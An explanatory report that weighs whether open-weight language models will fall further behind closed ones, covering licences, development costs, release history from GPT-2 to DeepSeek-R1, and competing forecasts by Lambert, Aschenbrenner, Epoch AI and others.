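# Will open AI models fall behind closed ones as companies lose reasons to release them?

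## What open-weight models are and how they came to be released

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run. This report is mostly about large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and agents that write software. Some developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, publish their model files on public repositories such as Hugging Face. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed, which means they sell access but don't release the files. The best publicly available model has usually been closed, with the best open-weight model some months behind.

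### What a download contains

A language model predicts the next token, meaning a word or a piece of a word, from the preceding tokens. Engineers write the model's architecture, the rules by which numbers pass from one layer of the network to the next. The weights are the numbers those rules use, and they are set by training. They start out random. The model predicts the next token in a passage, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely, and the cycle repeats over trillions of tokens. Developers usually train a model first on a very large general collection of text (pretraining), then on narrower material such as question answering (post-training, or fine-tuning), as Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) describe in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*. Post-training now often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an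 algorithm adjusts the weights to reinforce whatever led to success.

The finished weights are a set of files, sometimes a very large one. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) gave the download size as 1.56 terabytes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

Whoever holds the files can run the model without sending data to its maker. They can also train it further for their own purposes, study how it works internally, or host it for others and charge for the service. On the day Moonshot published the K3 weights, Willison found seven providers already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Most charged the same price as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

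In practice, a model's size limits who can use these freedoms. Analysts cited by Outlook Business expected few users to run K3 on their own machines because of the computing cost. For everyone else, open weights offer a choice of hosts. Smaller models are easier to run locally. Alibaba says its 27-billion-weight model runs on consumer hardware, and even on a laptop if the weights are stored at lower precision, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*.

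The download usually leaves out the raw training data, the methods used to clean and select it, and the exact training procedure. In *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compares such a release to a cake without its recipe. Others can add icing but cannot change the ingredients or bake the cake again.

### From closed service to fully open model

Outsiders can use a *closed model* only through the developer's product or paid interface (API). The developer can turn customers away, and can change or retire the model at any time. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the weights but may keep everything else secret. A *fully open model* also comes with its training data, code and recipe, so that others can study how it was made and rebuild it.

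The best-known attempt to set a standard for open-source AI is the Open Source AI Definition. The Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998, published the first stable version in October 2024. The definition requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose without asking permission. So that people can exercise these freedoms, the developer must supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

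That last requirement does not mean publishing all the data. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, developers must share whatever data the law lets them pass on and describe the rest in detail. For medical data, the description should allow a hospital to assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients. Some people in the field wanted full access to all training data, but the organisation replied that this would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. The compromise makes its definition somewhat looser than "fully open" as used here.

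Even so, few prominent models meet the definition. When volunteers tested models against it, Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, OLMo from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and Google's T5 passed, along with two models from the LLM360 project. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and Elon Musk's Grok failed because of missing components, incompatible legal terms or both. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the definition, and none came with the required information about data. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) examined 40 downloadable models. Half had a licence that the Open Source Initiative approves for software, but none met the AI definition.

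These zeros describe only well-known models. Mozilla's chief technology officer, introducing the same report, points to a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together. Openness also comes in degrees, so the European Open Source AI Index scores training code, data, documentation and licence separately. OLMo scores far higher on that index than Llama, which has almost nothing open except its weights.

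### What a model costs to make

Newspaper figures for the cost of a model often refer to the final training run, which produces the weights people eventually use, but that run is a small part of the total cost. A company first trains many smaller models to see which ideas work, generates artificial training data, and trains full models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which final runs took 9.6%. The shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had disclosed their accounts before listing in Hong Kong. The MiniMax share is uncertain because it depends on a rough estimate for one family of video models, and it falls to about 12% without that family.

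Staff are the other large cost of development. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated that pay for research staff, including shares, made up 29–49% of the cost of developing a selection of leading models. Computing hardware made up 47–64%, and energy only 2–6%.

Once a model is on sale, the developer must also pay to serve it, that is, to run it for customers. Epoch AI, the research group for which Denain and Wu wrote, has put the main items side by side for three companies, in millions of dollars:

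| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing to serve customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (includes other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |
| Total spending | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |

The Anthropic column is less certain than the other two because it is based on press reports of the company's projections. It is also out of date as a guide to scale. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

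A rival company that downloads an open-weight model and hosts it pays for running the model and for its own staff, but contributes nothing towards the research, failed experiments or final training run unless the licence requires it to.

### Licences

The simplest licences are permissive ones such as MIT and Apache 2.0, both borrowed from software. They allow any use, including commercial hosting, as long as the user keeps the copyright notice and meets a few similar formalities. The Chinese business site Huxiu compared several Chinese developers' terms in August 2026 and found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash were under plain MIT (*开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了*, 2026). A permissive licence covers only the files people receive, which may not include the training data, so it does not by itself make a model fully open.

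Use-restricted licences forbid certain purposes or certain users. Meta's licence for Llama 2 is the classic example. Fortune (2023) reported that any organisation with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for a licence, a clause that affected only a few of Meta's largest competitors, and that nobody could use Llama 2 to improve other companies' language models. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* and *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* keep the 700-million clause and also bind users to an acceptable use policy. MiniMax set far tighter restrictions in April 2026, when it barred all commercial use of its M2.7 model without prior written permission, though it relaxed the terms for the successor two months later. For its video model H3, it excluded the United States, the European Union, Britain and South Korea, citing a copyright lawsuit and unsettled regulation.

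A newer type, the *revenue-share licence*, lets anyone download the model but requires some commercial users to pay the developer. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 lets anyone run, modify and sell copies of the model. But a company that offers language models as a service to others needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if the company and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than $20 million over any twelve months. Use inside a company is exempt. The threshold applies to total revenue, not just revenue from Kimi. As Huxiu points out, a start-up that earns $19 million a year entirely from selling access to models owes nothing, while a large cloud company could need an agreement from its first day of hosting K3.

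The licence sets no price. Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they would earn from K3 services. Alibaba set a threshold of $50 million for its flagship Qwen3.8-Max and extended the rule to makers of AI work assistants, which compete with its own products. It left the smaller Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0.

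### Why a release cannot be recalled

If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can patch it, block the accounts that misuse it, or switch it off. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this to copies that others have downloaded. It can delete the download page, but people who already have the weights can keep sharing them.

Built-in safeguards offer limited protection because they come from training, and further training can remove them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that this takes little money or effort, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken a model's safeguards by accident while adapting it to an innocent task. Licences also offer limited protection. Meta's terms forbade military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

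Because a release is permanent, a company that regrets its openness can only withhold future models. The world's stock of open-weight models therefore never shrinks, though it can become outdated if companies stop releasing new ones.

### From GPT-2 to DeepSeek-R1

Until 2019, AI researchers commonly published their trained models. In February of that year, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that generated unusually fluent text, but published only a much smaller version. The company feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November 2019, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

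GPT-3 followed in 2020 and was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI never published its weights, and customers used it through a paid interface. Safety was still one of OpenAI's reasons, since a company can cut off people who abuse a service. OpenAI also wanted sales to help pay for further research, and it said that few outsiders could have run so large a model anyway. Volunteers and public institutions tried to provide open alternatives. EleutherAI released GPT-J in 2021, and in 2022 the BigScience project used a French public supercomputer to train BLOOM, a model about the size of GPT-3.

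Large-scale corporate release began with Meta. In February 2023 the company announced Llama and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, for non-commercial use only. Within about a week, somebody had posted the files online for anyone to download. On 18 July 2023 Meta published Llama 2 under the licence described above, which made it free for nearly all businesses. OpenUK's *AI Openness* (2026) starts its history of open AI on that date. The French start-up Mistral released its first model that September under Apache 2.0. A year after Llama 2, Meta published a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights and presented it as the first open model at the frontier, meaning the highest capability then publicly available.

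In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released a model called V3 and reported that its final training run had cost about $5.6 million. DeepSeek said this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but much of the press coverage omitted that. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's closed o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming, only months after OpenAI first showed o1. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and expressly allowed others to train their own models on R1's output, a practice known as distillation. A week after R1's release, Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion of market value in a single day.

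### The question

R1 showed that a company could give away a model close to the frontier. It is less clear whether companies will keep doing so. Strong models cost more to develop every year, and a company that releases one gives rivals a product they did not pay to develop. One long-standing prediction is that companies will therefore stop publishing their best models once those models earn substantial revenue, that non-profit developers cannot afford to build replacements, and that open models will fall a generation or more behind.

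Open models matter partly because they increase competition. When several firms host the same model, customers can switch between them, and a good free model limits what the owners of closed ones can charge. Epoch AI argued at the end of 2025 that the small lead of frontier models would make it hard for a company to keep its market without constantly improving. If open models fell much further behind, that pressure would ease.

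Open models also matter to researchers, because a company may later change or withdraw a closed model, and then nobody can repeat the work done with it. Stoltz and colleagues advise social scientists to start with small, open models for this reason. Much of that work would still be possible if open models fell far behind closed ones. Research into how the most capable models work internally would suffer more, because outsiders need a model's weights to study it this way.

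The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare for dangerous capabilities. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, the skills involved in attacking and defending computer systems. Defenders therefore have roughly that long between the first appearance of a new offensive skill in a closed model, whose developer can still restrict it, and its appearance in an open-weight model, which no one can take back. If open models fall further behind, defenders gain time, but customers and researchers lose access to models near the frontier.

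## The argument that open models will fall behind

The prediction took shape in the spring of 2023, when some people in the industry expected open models to win. SemiAnalysis's *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (2023) published a leaked internal memo in which a Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over developers who shared their models. The engineer wrote that open developers were doing things with $100 and 13 billion weights that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion, and that nobody would pay for a restricted model when free ones were about as good.

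### Building on what companies share

Will Douglas Heaven took the opposite view that same month in MIT Technology Review (2023), arguing that the new free chatbots owed much of their quality to a few expensive models that companies had chosen to share. Hugging Face, for example, had built HuggingChat on Open Assistant, an adaptation of Meta's LLaMA that some 13,000 volunteers had helped to train. Other projects used the Pile, a huge text collection from EleutherAI, and EleutherAI existed only because OpenAI had described GPT-3 in enough detail for volunteers to try to replicate it.

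Companies could therefore cut off open developers by withholding either weights or methods. OpenAI had already begun to withhold methods. Its report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, and gave competition and safety as the reasons. Meta was still sharing weights, but Joelle Pineau, then managing director of Meta AI, told Heaven she did not know whether it would continue for the next five years. If the risks grew, she said, Meta might share its models only with trusted academics under confidentiality agreements.

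Stella Biderman, the executive director of EleutherAI, explained why others could not easily take Meta's place. A large model has to be trained across many processors, and few people knew how to wire them together and keep them running. She said most groups could in practice train models of no more than 6 to 10 billion weights, compared with 65 billion for the largest LLaMA and 175 billion for GPT-3. EleutherAI's largest model had taken three and a half months to train on computers paid for by a cloud company, and would otherwise have cost about $400,000. Biderman expected only a handful of organisations to keep training large models from scratch while everyone else adapted the results. Heaven concluded that if those organisations stopped releasing their models, open developers would be "stuck with last-generation's models".

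Revenue was only part of this early argument. Meta was worried about misuse and liability, and Biderman told Heaven that releasing models carried real dangers. But she also thought it was important for some of the people studying AI to have no financial stake in it. In her statement to a US Senate forum, *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, she asked for more funding for open research and warned against a trend towards secrecy and privatisation.

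### What secret methods are worth

A year later, in *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner tried to estimate how much of an advantage better methods provide. He calculated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about threefold a year, and that each year better algorithms cut the computing power needed for the same result to roughly a third. Together, these amounted to about a tenfold gain each year.

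As long as researchers published their algorithms, everyone gained from the improvements. Aschenbrenner thought this was why open models were already fairly good. But the leading labs had stopped publishing. He also expected them to run short of internet text to train on. Further progress would then depend on new techniques, such as letting models practise on problems and learn from their mistakes, and the labs would keep these secret too. He predicted "far more divergence" between closed and open models, with a few American labs ahead by the equivalent of 10 or 100 times as much computing power, or more. If computing power and algorithms together bring a tenfold gain each year, a lead of 10 or 100 times amounts to one or two years.

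By the end of 2025, the leading American labs were still keeping their methods secret, and Meta was no longer the main supplier of strong open models, much as Heaven had feared. But Chinese companies had replaced Meta, and open models had not fallen further behind. Nathan Lambert, a prominent advocate of open models who has worked on Ai2's OLMo models, wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that the lag was holding steady at about six months.

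*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded Aschenbrenner's forecast for open models as wrong. It also considered a more charitable reading, that he meant only that the very best model would remain closed, which has happened. But Aschenbrenner also wanted the United States to guard weights and algorithms as state secrets. That makes most sense if rivals cannot soon reach the same level by other means. If they can download a nearly equal model a few months later, secrecy does little more than delay them. A commenter objected that open models were still far behind, and that heavy investment in closed companies showed that investors believed in their advantage.

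Another defence of Aschenbrenner is that he expected a wide lead only if the labs protected their secrets, and he thought their security was so poor that China might well obtain them. Leaks could therefore explain a small lag even if he was right about how much the secrets were worth. But they cannot fully explain it, because DeepSeek also made real improvements to the design of its models, according to the scorecard.

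### Why Lambert expects closed labs to draw ahead

In February 2026, Lambert thought that by far the most likely outcome was for open models to stay six to nine months behind closed ones. By April, in *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, he expected the American closed labs to draw clearly ahead. He said he was surprised that they had not already done so, given how much more computing power they had. He gave his reasons in a series of essays that spring.

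One reason open models may fall behind is the success of AI agents that do office and programming work. In December 2025 many programmers changed how they worked because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, running in a tool called Claude Code, had become good enough to do much of their coding. In late May 2026 Lambert wrote in his newsletter *Interconnects* that no open model had yet caused a similar change, and that it might take twelve months or more for one to do so. Even Google had no real competitor to Claude Code. People who depend on agents will pay a high price for the best one, and that revenue funds the next model. The companies that run the agents also see where the agents fail in real work, and could train new models directly on users' feedback. A developer whose model runs on other companies' computers gets much less of this information.

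Lambert also expects training data to become harder to obtain. Programmers have put vast amounts of code on public sites, which helps everyone who trains a coding model. Labs are now moving on to accounting, law and healthcare, where much of the useful material is private. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026), he describes a market in training environments, which are simulated tasks that models practise on. The leading American labs pay enormous sums for new environments, and their followers buy the same ones later at a steep discount. This helps the followers keep pace, but they always remain some way behind.

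Lambert's third reason is computing power. He cited Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 25% of the total, Meta and OpenAI 11% each and Anthropic 6%, all far more than any Chinese developer. He therefore did not expect an open-weight model to match Claude Mythos during 2026. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April and given it to only a few partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

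That prediction failed within months. On 30 October Lambert wrote that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, had crossed the same threshold "by all measures", and that its weights had been public for more than a month. His expectation about agents also looks too pessimistic. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue soar. That judgment doesn't cover all such tasks, and both cases concern software, where Lambert had always expected open models to stay close. They provide little evidence about law or accounting, where he thinks followers will struggle most.

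### The premises

The full argument combines points from all these writers. In its strongest form it has five premises.

1. Training a frontier model costs more every year. Lambert describes a shift from millions of dollars to billions.
2. The more a model can earn, the more its developer gives up by releasing it. Lambert expects a growing number of companies to release small models, and a shrinking number to release models near the frontier.
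3. Developers without a commercial motive lack the money and computing power to fill the gap. According to Lambert, rising costs have already begun to push non-profits out of frontier training.
4. Rivals cannot copy what a company withholds, whether that is an algorithm, a dataset, feedback from users or a model that outsiders never get to query.
5. A company that keeps its best model for its own research improves faster than rivals that have to work without it.

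The first three points lead Lambert to conclude, in *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* (2026), that the only stable way to pay for open models near the frontier is for many companies to share the cost.

### Three meanings of "falling behind"

People who say that open models will fall behind may mean that the current lag will persist, that it will grow, or that companies will stop releasing strong models. The argument's premises support some of these claims better than others.

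If followers' budgets rise as fast as costs, their lag stays constant. Suppose a follower always has a tenth of the leader's computing power and learns about better algorithms as soon as the leader does. On Aschenbrenner's figures, computing power and algorithms together improve tenfold in a year, so the follower reaches the leader's present level a year from now. By then both have tripled their computing power, so the follower is still a year behind. This may be why a very large advantage in computing power has produced a lag of only months. Lambert similarly wonders whether performance rises only with the logarithm of computing power, so that each equal gain takes a multiple of the computing power the last one took.

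The lag *grows* only if followers fall further behind each year in money or methods. If the follower in this example must invent its own algorithms and improves them half as fast as the leader, it falls about three months further behind each year. If it knows all the leader's algorithms but its computing power stops growing, it loses about six months a year. These are rough estimates based on 2024 growth rates, but they show why funding and secrecy matter more to this forecast than the current difference in size.

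Lambert thinks funding will fail first. In April he expected Chinese developers to have trouble raising money as early as the end of 2026, with the effect on their models visible three to nine months later. If his timing is right, the lag behind closed models would not yet reflect this. In November he added that Nvidia's generous support for open models would probably end after the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Lambert quotes Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, who thinks skilled researchers are scarcer than money. Patel notes that Google DeepMind, Meta and the makers of Grok have regularly fallen behind the best Chinese developers while spending more.

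An *end to strong releases* would be a business decision, and it could come while the lag was small. A company three months behind the frontier may stop publishing weights because its model has become good enough to sell. The premise that valuable models cost more to give away supports this forecast most directly. It also matters that non-profits lack money, because it means nobody would replace the companies that stopped. If every company stopped, the best open model would stay the same while closed models improved, and the lag would grow by a month every month. If companies instead published only smaller or older models, the lag would grow at first but might then stay steady.

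| Forecast | What it depends on | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Steady lag | Followers' budgets keep pace with leaders' and methods spread | The lag moves well outside its usual range, in either direction, and stays there for several generations |
| Growing lag | Followers run short of money, cannot copy secret methods, or lack the models that leaders use for research | The lag stays flat or shrinks over several generations while leaders' spending multiplies |
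| End to strong releases | Companies earn more by withholding their best models, and nobody else can afford to replace them | Companies go on releasing flagship models that earn substantial revenue, or newcomers replace those that stop |

Meta's retreat is weak evidence for the last forecast, because Chinese developers took its place. Amazon also released an open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026, which Lambert places about six months behind the frontier. A release is weak evidence against the forecast, though, if the model was never likely to earn much. The best test is whether a company that already makes good money from its strongest model publishes the next one.

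The phrase "a generation behind" makes it harder to tell these forecasts apart. According to Epoch AI, the lag has averaged four months since January 2026, and the capability gap has been about as large as the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. In that sense open models are already a generation behind, as Heaven predicted, even though the lag is short and could stay short. The scorecard's author would reconsider Aschenbrenner's forecast only if the lag stayed above about 18 months for two generations in a row. Open models could fall further behind, with the lag doubling from four months to eight, and still be far from that threshold.

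### When companies keep their best models for research

The claim about internal research could matter most, because it implies that the leaders' progress will accelerate. In this scenario, a company trains a model that is unusually good at AI research and keeps it for internal use. Thousands of copies write code, run experiments and prepare training data, so the company's next model arrives sooner and is better still. Rivals cannot use the model, train on its outputs or see the methods it discovers.

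Aschenbrenner thought that automated researchers might eventually make ten years of algorithmic progress in one. A follower that improved at the ordinary rate and learned nothing from the leader would need a decade to match that year's progress. Even a follower only a year behind would be much less capable relative to the leader than a follower a year behind is today.

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research, leaves out open models. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”…* (2025) criticised the omission. A co-author of the scenario defended it by saying that a year is already a long time in AI, and that a model that far behind would be irrelevant once AI was rapidly improving itself. The critic asked for research to support this, and the reply was that it follows if progress speeds up as much as the scenario assumes. The critic also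 pointed out that a model capable of helping to make a biological weapon does not become harmless because a better one exists. Open models could therefore fall hopelessly behind closed ones and still matter a great deal for safety.

Using a withheld model internally widens the lag more if that model is much better than those on sale. Followers also use AI in their research, and they can pay for closed models or run open ones. If the leader sells its new model within a few weeks, followers soon have most of the same help. In *Open and closed models are on different exponentials* (2026), Lambert expects the leading labs to wait longer before letting other developers build on their best models, partly to prevent distillation and because computing capacity is scarce. But he calls claims that self-improvement will give closed labs an unassailable lead "overblown".

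Comparisons between public models can test this claim only after a delay, because they leave out models that companies use internally but have not released. If the claim is right, newly released closed models should eventually have a growing lead over the best open one. If AI does more and more of the leading labs' research and that lead does not grow, then either AI's help is worth less than Aschenbrenner supposed or followers are getting nearly as much of it.

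## The arguments that open models will keep pace or need not

People who doubt the prediction disagree about what will happen instead. Some expect open models to stay a few months behind indefinitely, and others expect them to catch up completely. Lambert thinks closed models will keep their lead, but open ones can still do well because they will increasingly be used for different work.

### A steady lag

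Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Open models' lag of only a few months therefore needs explaining.

The usual explanation for open models keeping pace is that copying takes fewer resources than discovery. A leading lab tries many ideas, and most of them fail. Its rivals learn which one worked, and even knowing only that something is possible helps them decide where to put their effort. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon ran after the first had done it. Within months of OpenAI showing o1 in September 2024, several other developers had produced reasoning models. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, while a rough guess for o1 is ten times that. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold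 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

Methods also spread when researchers gossip or change jobs. Lambert writes that researchers in Silicon Valley chat with friends after work about their labs' latest technical secrets. Chinese labs go further and publish their methods, so that each can build on the others' work. Because research takes up most of a developer's computing, publishing lets these labs share their largest computing expense. Lambert (2026) suggests in *How open model ecosystems compound* that this may keep them going for longer than outsiders expect.

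Copying could also keep the lag roughly constant. A developer far behind the leader has plenty to copy and improves quickly. As it gets closer, it has less to copy and has to make more of its own discoveries.

None of this helps unless somebody keeps releasing weights. People who expect a steady lag assume that some company will always gain by undercutting the leader. After R1, the Chinese search company Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models and released ERNIE 4.5 openly, citing DeepSeek as a reason. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, Lambert quotes the investor Bill Gurley, who wrote in 2011 that Google gave away the Android operating system and the Chrome browser to protect its search business. Google wanted every layer between itself and the consumer to be free. Chip makers and cloud companies could treat AI models the same way, because cheaper models increase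 demand for the computing they sell. Amazon, which released Ergo in December, makes its own chips and rents out computers.

Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. Leading labs copy too, and open models are especially easy to learn from. Leading labs can also outbid rivals for staff. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day it appeared would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would have advanced further by then. MiniMax and Z.ai also use most of their research computing on experiments, which they would hardly need to do if copying took almost no resources. Epoch AI thinks distillation probably narrows the gap by a factor of several, but not by the full factor of ten.

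Epoch AI tentatively suggests that the lag has stayed steady because followers' computing power has grown about as fast as the leaders'. If so, the lag is less likely to stay steady than it would be if copying explained it, because the enormous data centres now under construction in the United States could make the leaders' computing power grow faster than the followers' within a year or two.

Copying is also cheap only because someone else paid for the original research. The computer scientist Artzi writes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that, if the accusations of distillation are right, open models are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". In that case, they could keep pace only while closed labs kept selling access to their best models.

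Gurley's argument is weaker for AI as well. He thought Google could afford to give software away because each extra copy cost almost nothing. Copying a model's weights also costs almost nothing, but the model needs replacing within months, and Lambert thinks few companies can justify giving models away when staying competitive costs billions of dollars.

### Catching up completely

The case for full convergence was popular with investors in the first half of 2026. A memo dated 20 May, in A Letter Day's *The Structural Case for Open-Source AI* (2026), says the capability gap "has nearly closed". It lists five independent families of models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, GLM and Mistral) that it says reached frontier quality at almost the same time, which is harder to attribute to luck than a single company catching up. It also notes that GLM-5.1 beat Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, a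 programming benchmark.

Open models were also close behind on the Intelligence Index, a widely quoted measure of capability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. At the end of April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) scored the two best open-weight models at 54 and GPT-5.5 at 60. When Kimi K3 appeared in July, before Moonshot had published its weights, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it third, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

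Cloutier and colleagues make a more careful case. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, because developers train towards a popular test until nearly every model does well on it and its scores no longer separate them. Each era begins when a closed lab jumps ahead, and the others then work out what it did. The time open models took to catch up roughly halved with each era. Llama 3.1 took about 17 months to pass GPT-3.5 Turbo in the first, a revised R1 took 8.5 months to match the first version of o1 in the second, and Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5 in the third, the era of agents.

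However, repeated halving never reaches zero. The next halving would bring the catch-up time to about 2.4 months, less than the three months that Epoch AI allows for a training run. Closed labs also sped up, releasing a model every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 days in the second and every 51 days in the third. Dividing the catch-up times by these intervals gives about 2.4, 2.2 and 2.9 releases. These figures are rough because some releases were minor, but measured in releases, open models do not appear to have gotten closer, even though the catch-up time in months fell.

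Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose for the third era. They still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better products around it and partly because developers can raise a model's scores by training it on tasks that closely resemble a public test.

### The forecast of parity on 3 December 2026

In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) estimated when open models would catch up with closed ones. Dborin took the best open model's score on the Intelligence Index at each point in time and looked up how much earlier a closed model had first reached that score. This lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero around 3 December 2026.

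Dborin is a founder of Doubleword, which sells model hosting and so has something to gain if customers believe that free models are about to match closed ones. But later results in the article undermine its headline. Dborin repeated the calculation for 18 benchmarks that Artificial Analysis had run, and the average lag stayed almost completely flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the other benchmarks it had grown moderately.

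Open models did not reach parity with closed ones by the forecast date. The day before, on 2 December, Lambert (2026) said in *Podcast #21* that Chinese open-weight models were four to six months behind the closed frontier, depending on the measure.

Progress in coding explains much of the difference between the two lines. The index combines the scores before calculating a single lag, so a strong result on one test can hide a weak one on another. Suppose a closed model scores 60 in both coding and science, and a later open model scores 80 in coding and 40 in science. Both average 60, so the index shows that the open model has caught up, although it is still well behind in science. An improvement like the one in coding also cannot be repeated, because once the lag is down to a month or two, it can shrink very little further.

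The starting point mattered too. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the same method on the same index and found that the lag had peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. A trend that begins near such a peak will slope downwards even if the lag is only returning to its usual level. The smallest lag in that analysis was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and by mid-June the lag had risen again to 3.4 months. These figures also favour open models slightly, because they give the lag on the day each record-breaking open model came out, and the lag then grows until the next one appears.

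A straight-line projection also leaves out why the lag was shrinking. A line that falls from ten months at the end of 2024 to zero at the end of 2026 would put open models about five months ahead by the end of 2027. Copying cannot produce that lead because, as Epoch AI points out, replication and distillation help a developer catch up, but to overtake the leader it has to innovate faster.

Finally, the index changed. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists two rebuilds in September and another in October. By then, the company had dropped every test used in June or replaced it with a harder version or a new test of science, programming or office work. Near the top of an old test, scores bunch together and small differences are mostly noise, so an open model can match a closed one on that test while still being weaker at harder tasks.

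On the old index, Dborin's line looked quite good until late October, when the new Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked about fourth, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Within days Artificial Analysis introduced the new version, on which eight closed models beat Kimi. Lambert thought the old index had overrated open models. He found the new one defensible but warned that it might not measure much of what businesses use open models for, since a quarter of its weight goes to science, where open models are especially weak.

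Other measures show that the gap can reopen after closing. According to the investor Tunguz (2026), open and closed models were roughly level for nearly a year after R1 on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Closed models then pulled ahead again with GPT-5.2 and Fable 5.

### Separate markets

In his March essay in Interconnects, Lambert estimates that open models have historically lagged closed ones by 6 to 18 months, longer than in his other estimates, and says the lag is more likely to grow than to shrink. He still sees a large future for open models, but he thinks too many of their developers are trying to compete at the frontier.

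Lambert distinguishes three kinds of model. The best closed models will do the most demanding office and programming work. The best open models will compete with them and be good enough for many purposes, including some valuable programming. The third kind, which interests Lambert most, is small open models that do one to three tasks extremely well. A frontier agent may repeat the same small task tens or hundreds of times during a job, and a specialised model could do that task ten times faster at a hundredth of the cost. A company could even run a single small model with several adapters, small sets of extra weights that each fit the model to a different internal task. It could also keep private files on its own machines and pass only a summary to a closed model such as Claude.

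In June, also in Interconnects, he wrote that he expects people who depend on coding agents to keep paying extra for the best one, and that he would pay $2,000 a month for the tools he was already using. Closed labs also design the model, the software around it and the systems that run it to work together, while an open model has to work on many companies' systems. He compares the best closed products to the iPhone.

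Lambert argues that companies automating a routine task, by contrast, look for a model that does it well enough, set it up, and often never replace it, because setting up another is expensive. A better model six months later makes little difference to them. He expects competition between hosts to push prices down towards the cost of the hardware. He predicts that this market will eventually be worth more than OpenAI and Anthropic combined, with the revenue spread over many companies. If he is right, open models' share of the AI work that cloud companies run should grow steadily over five to ten years.

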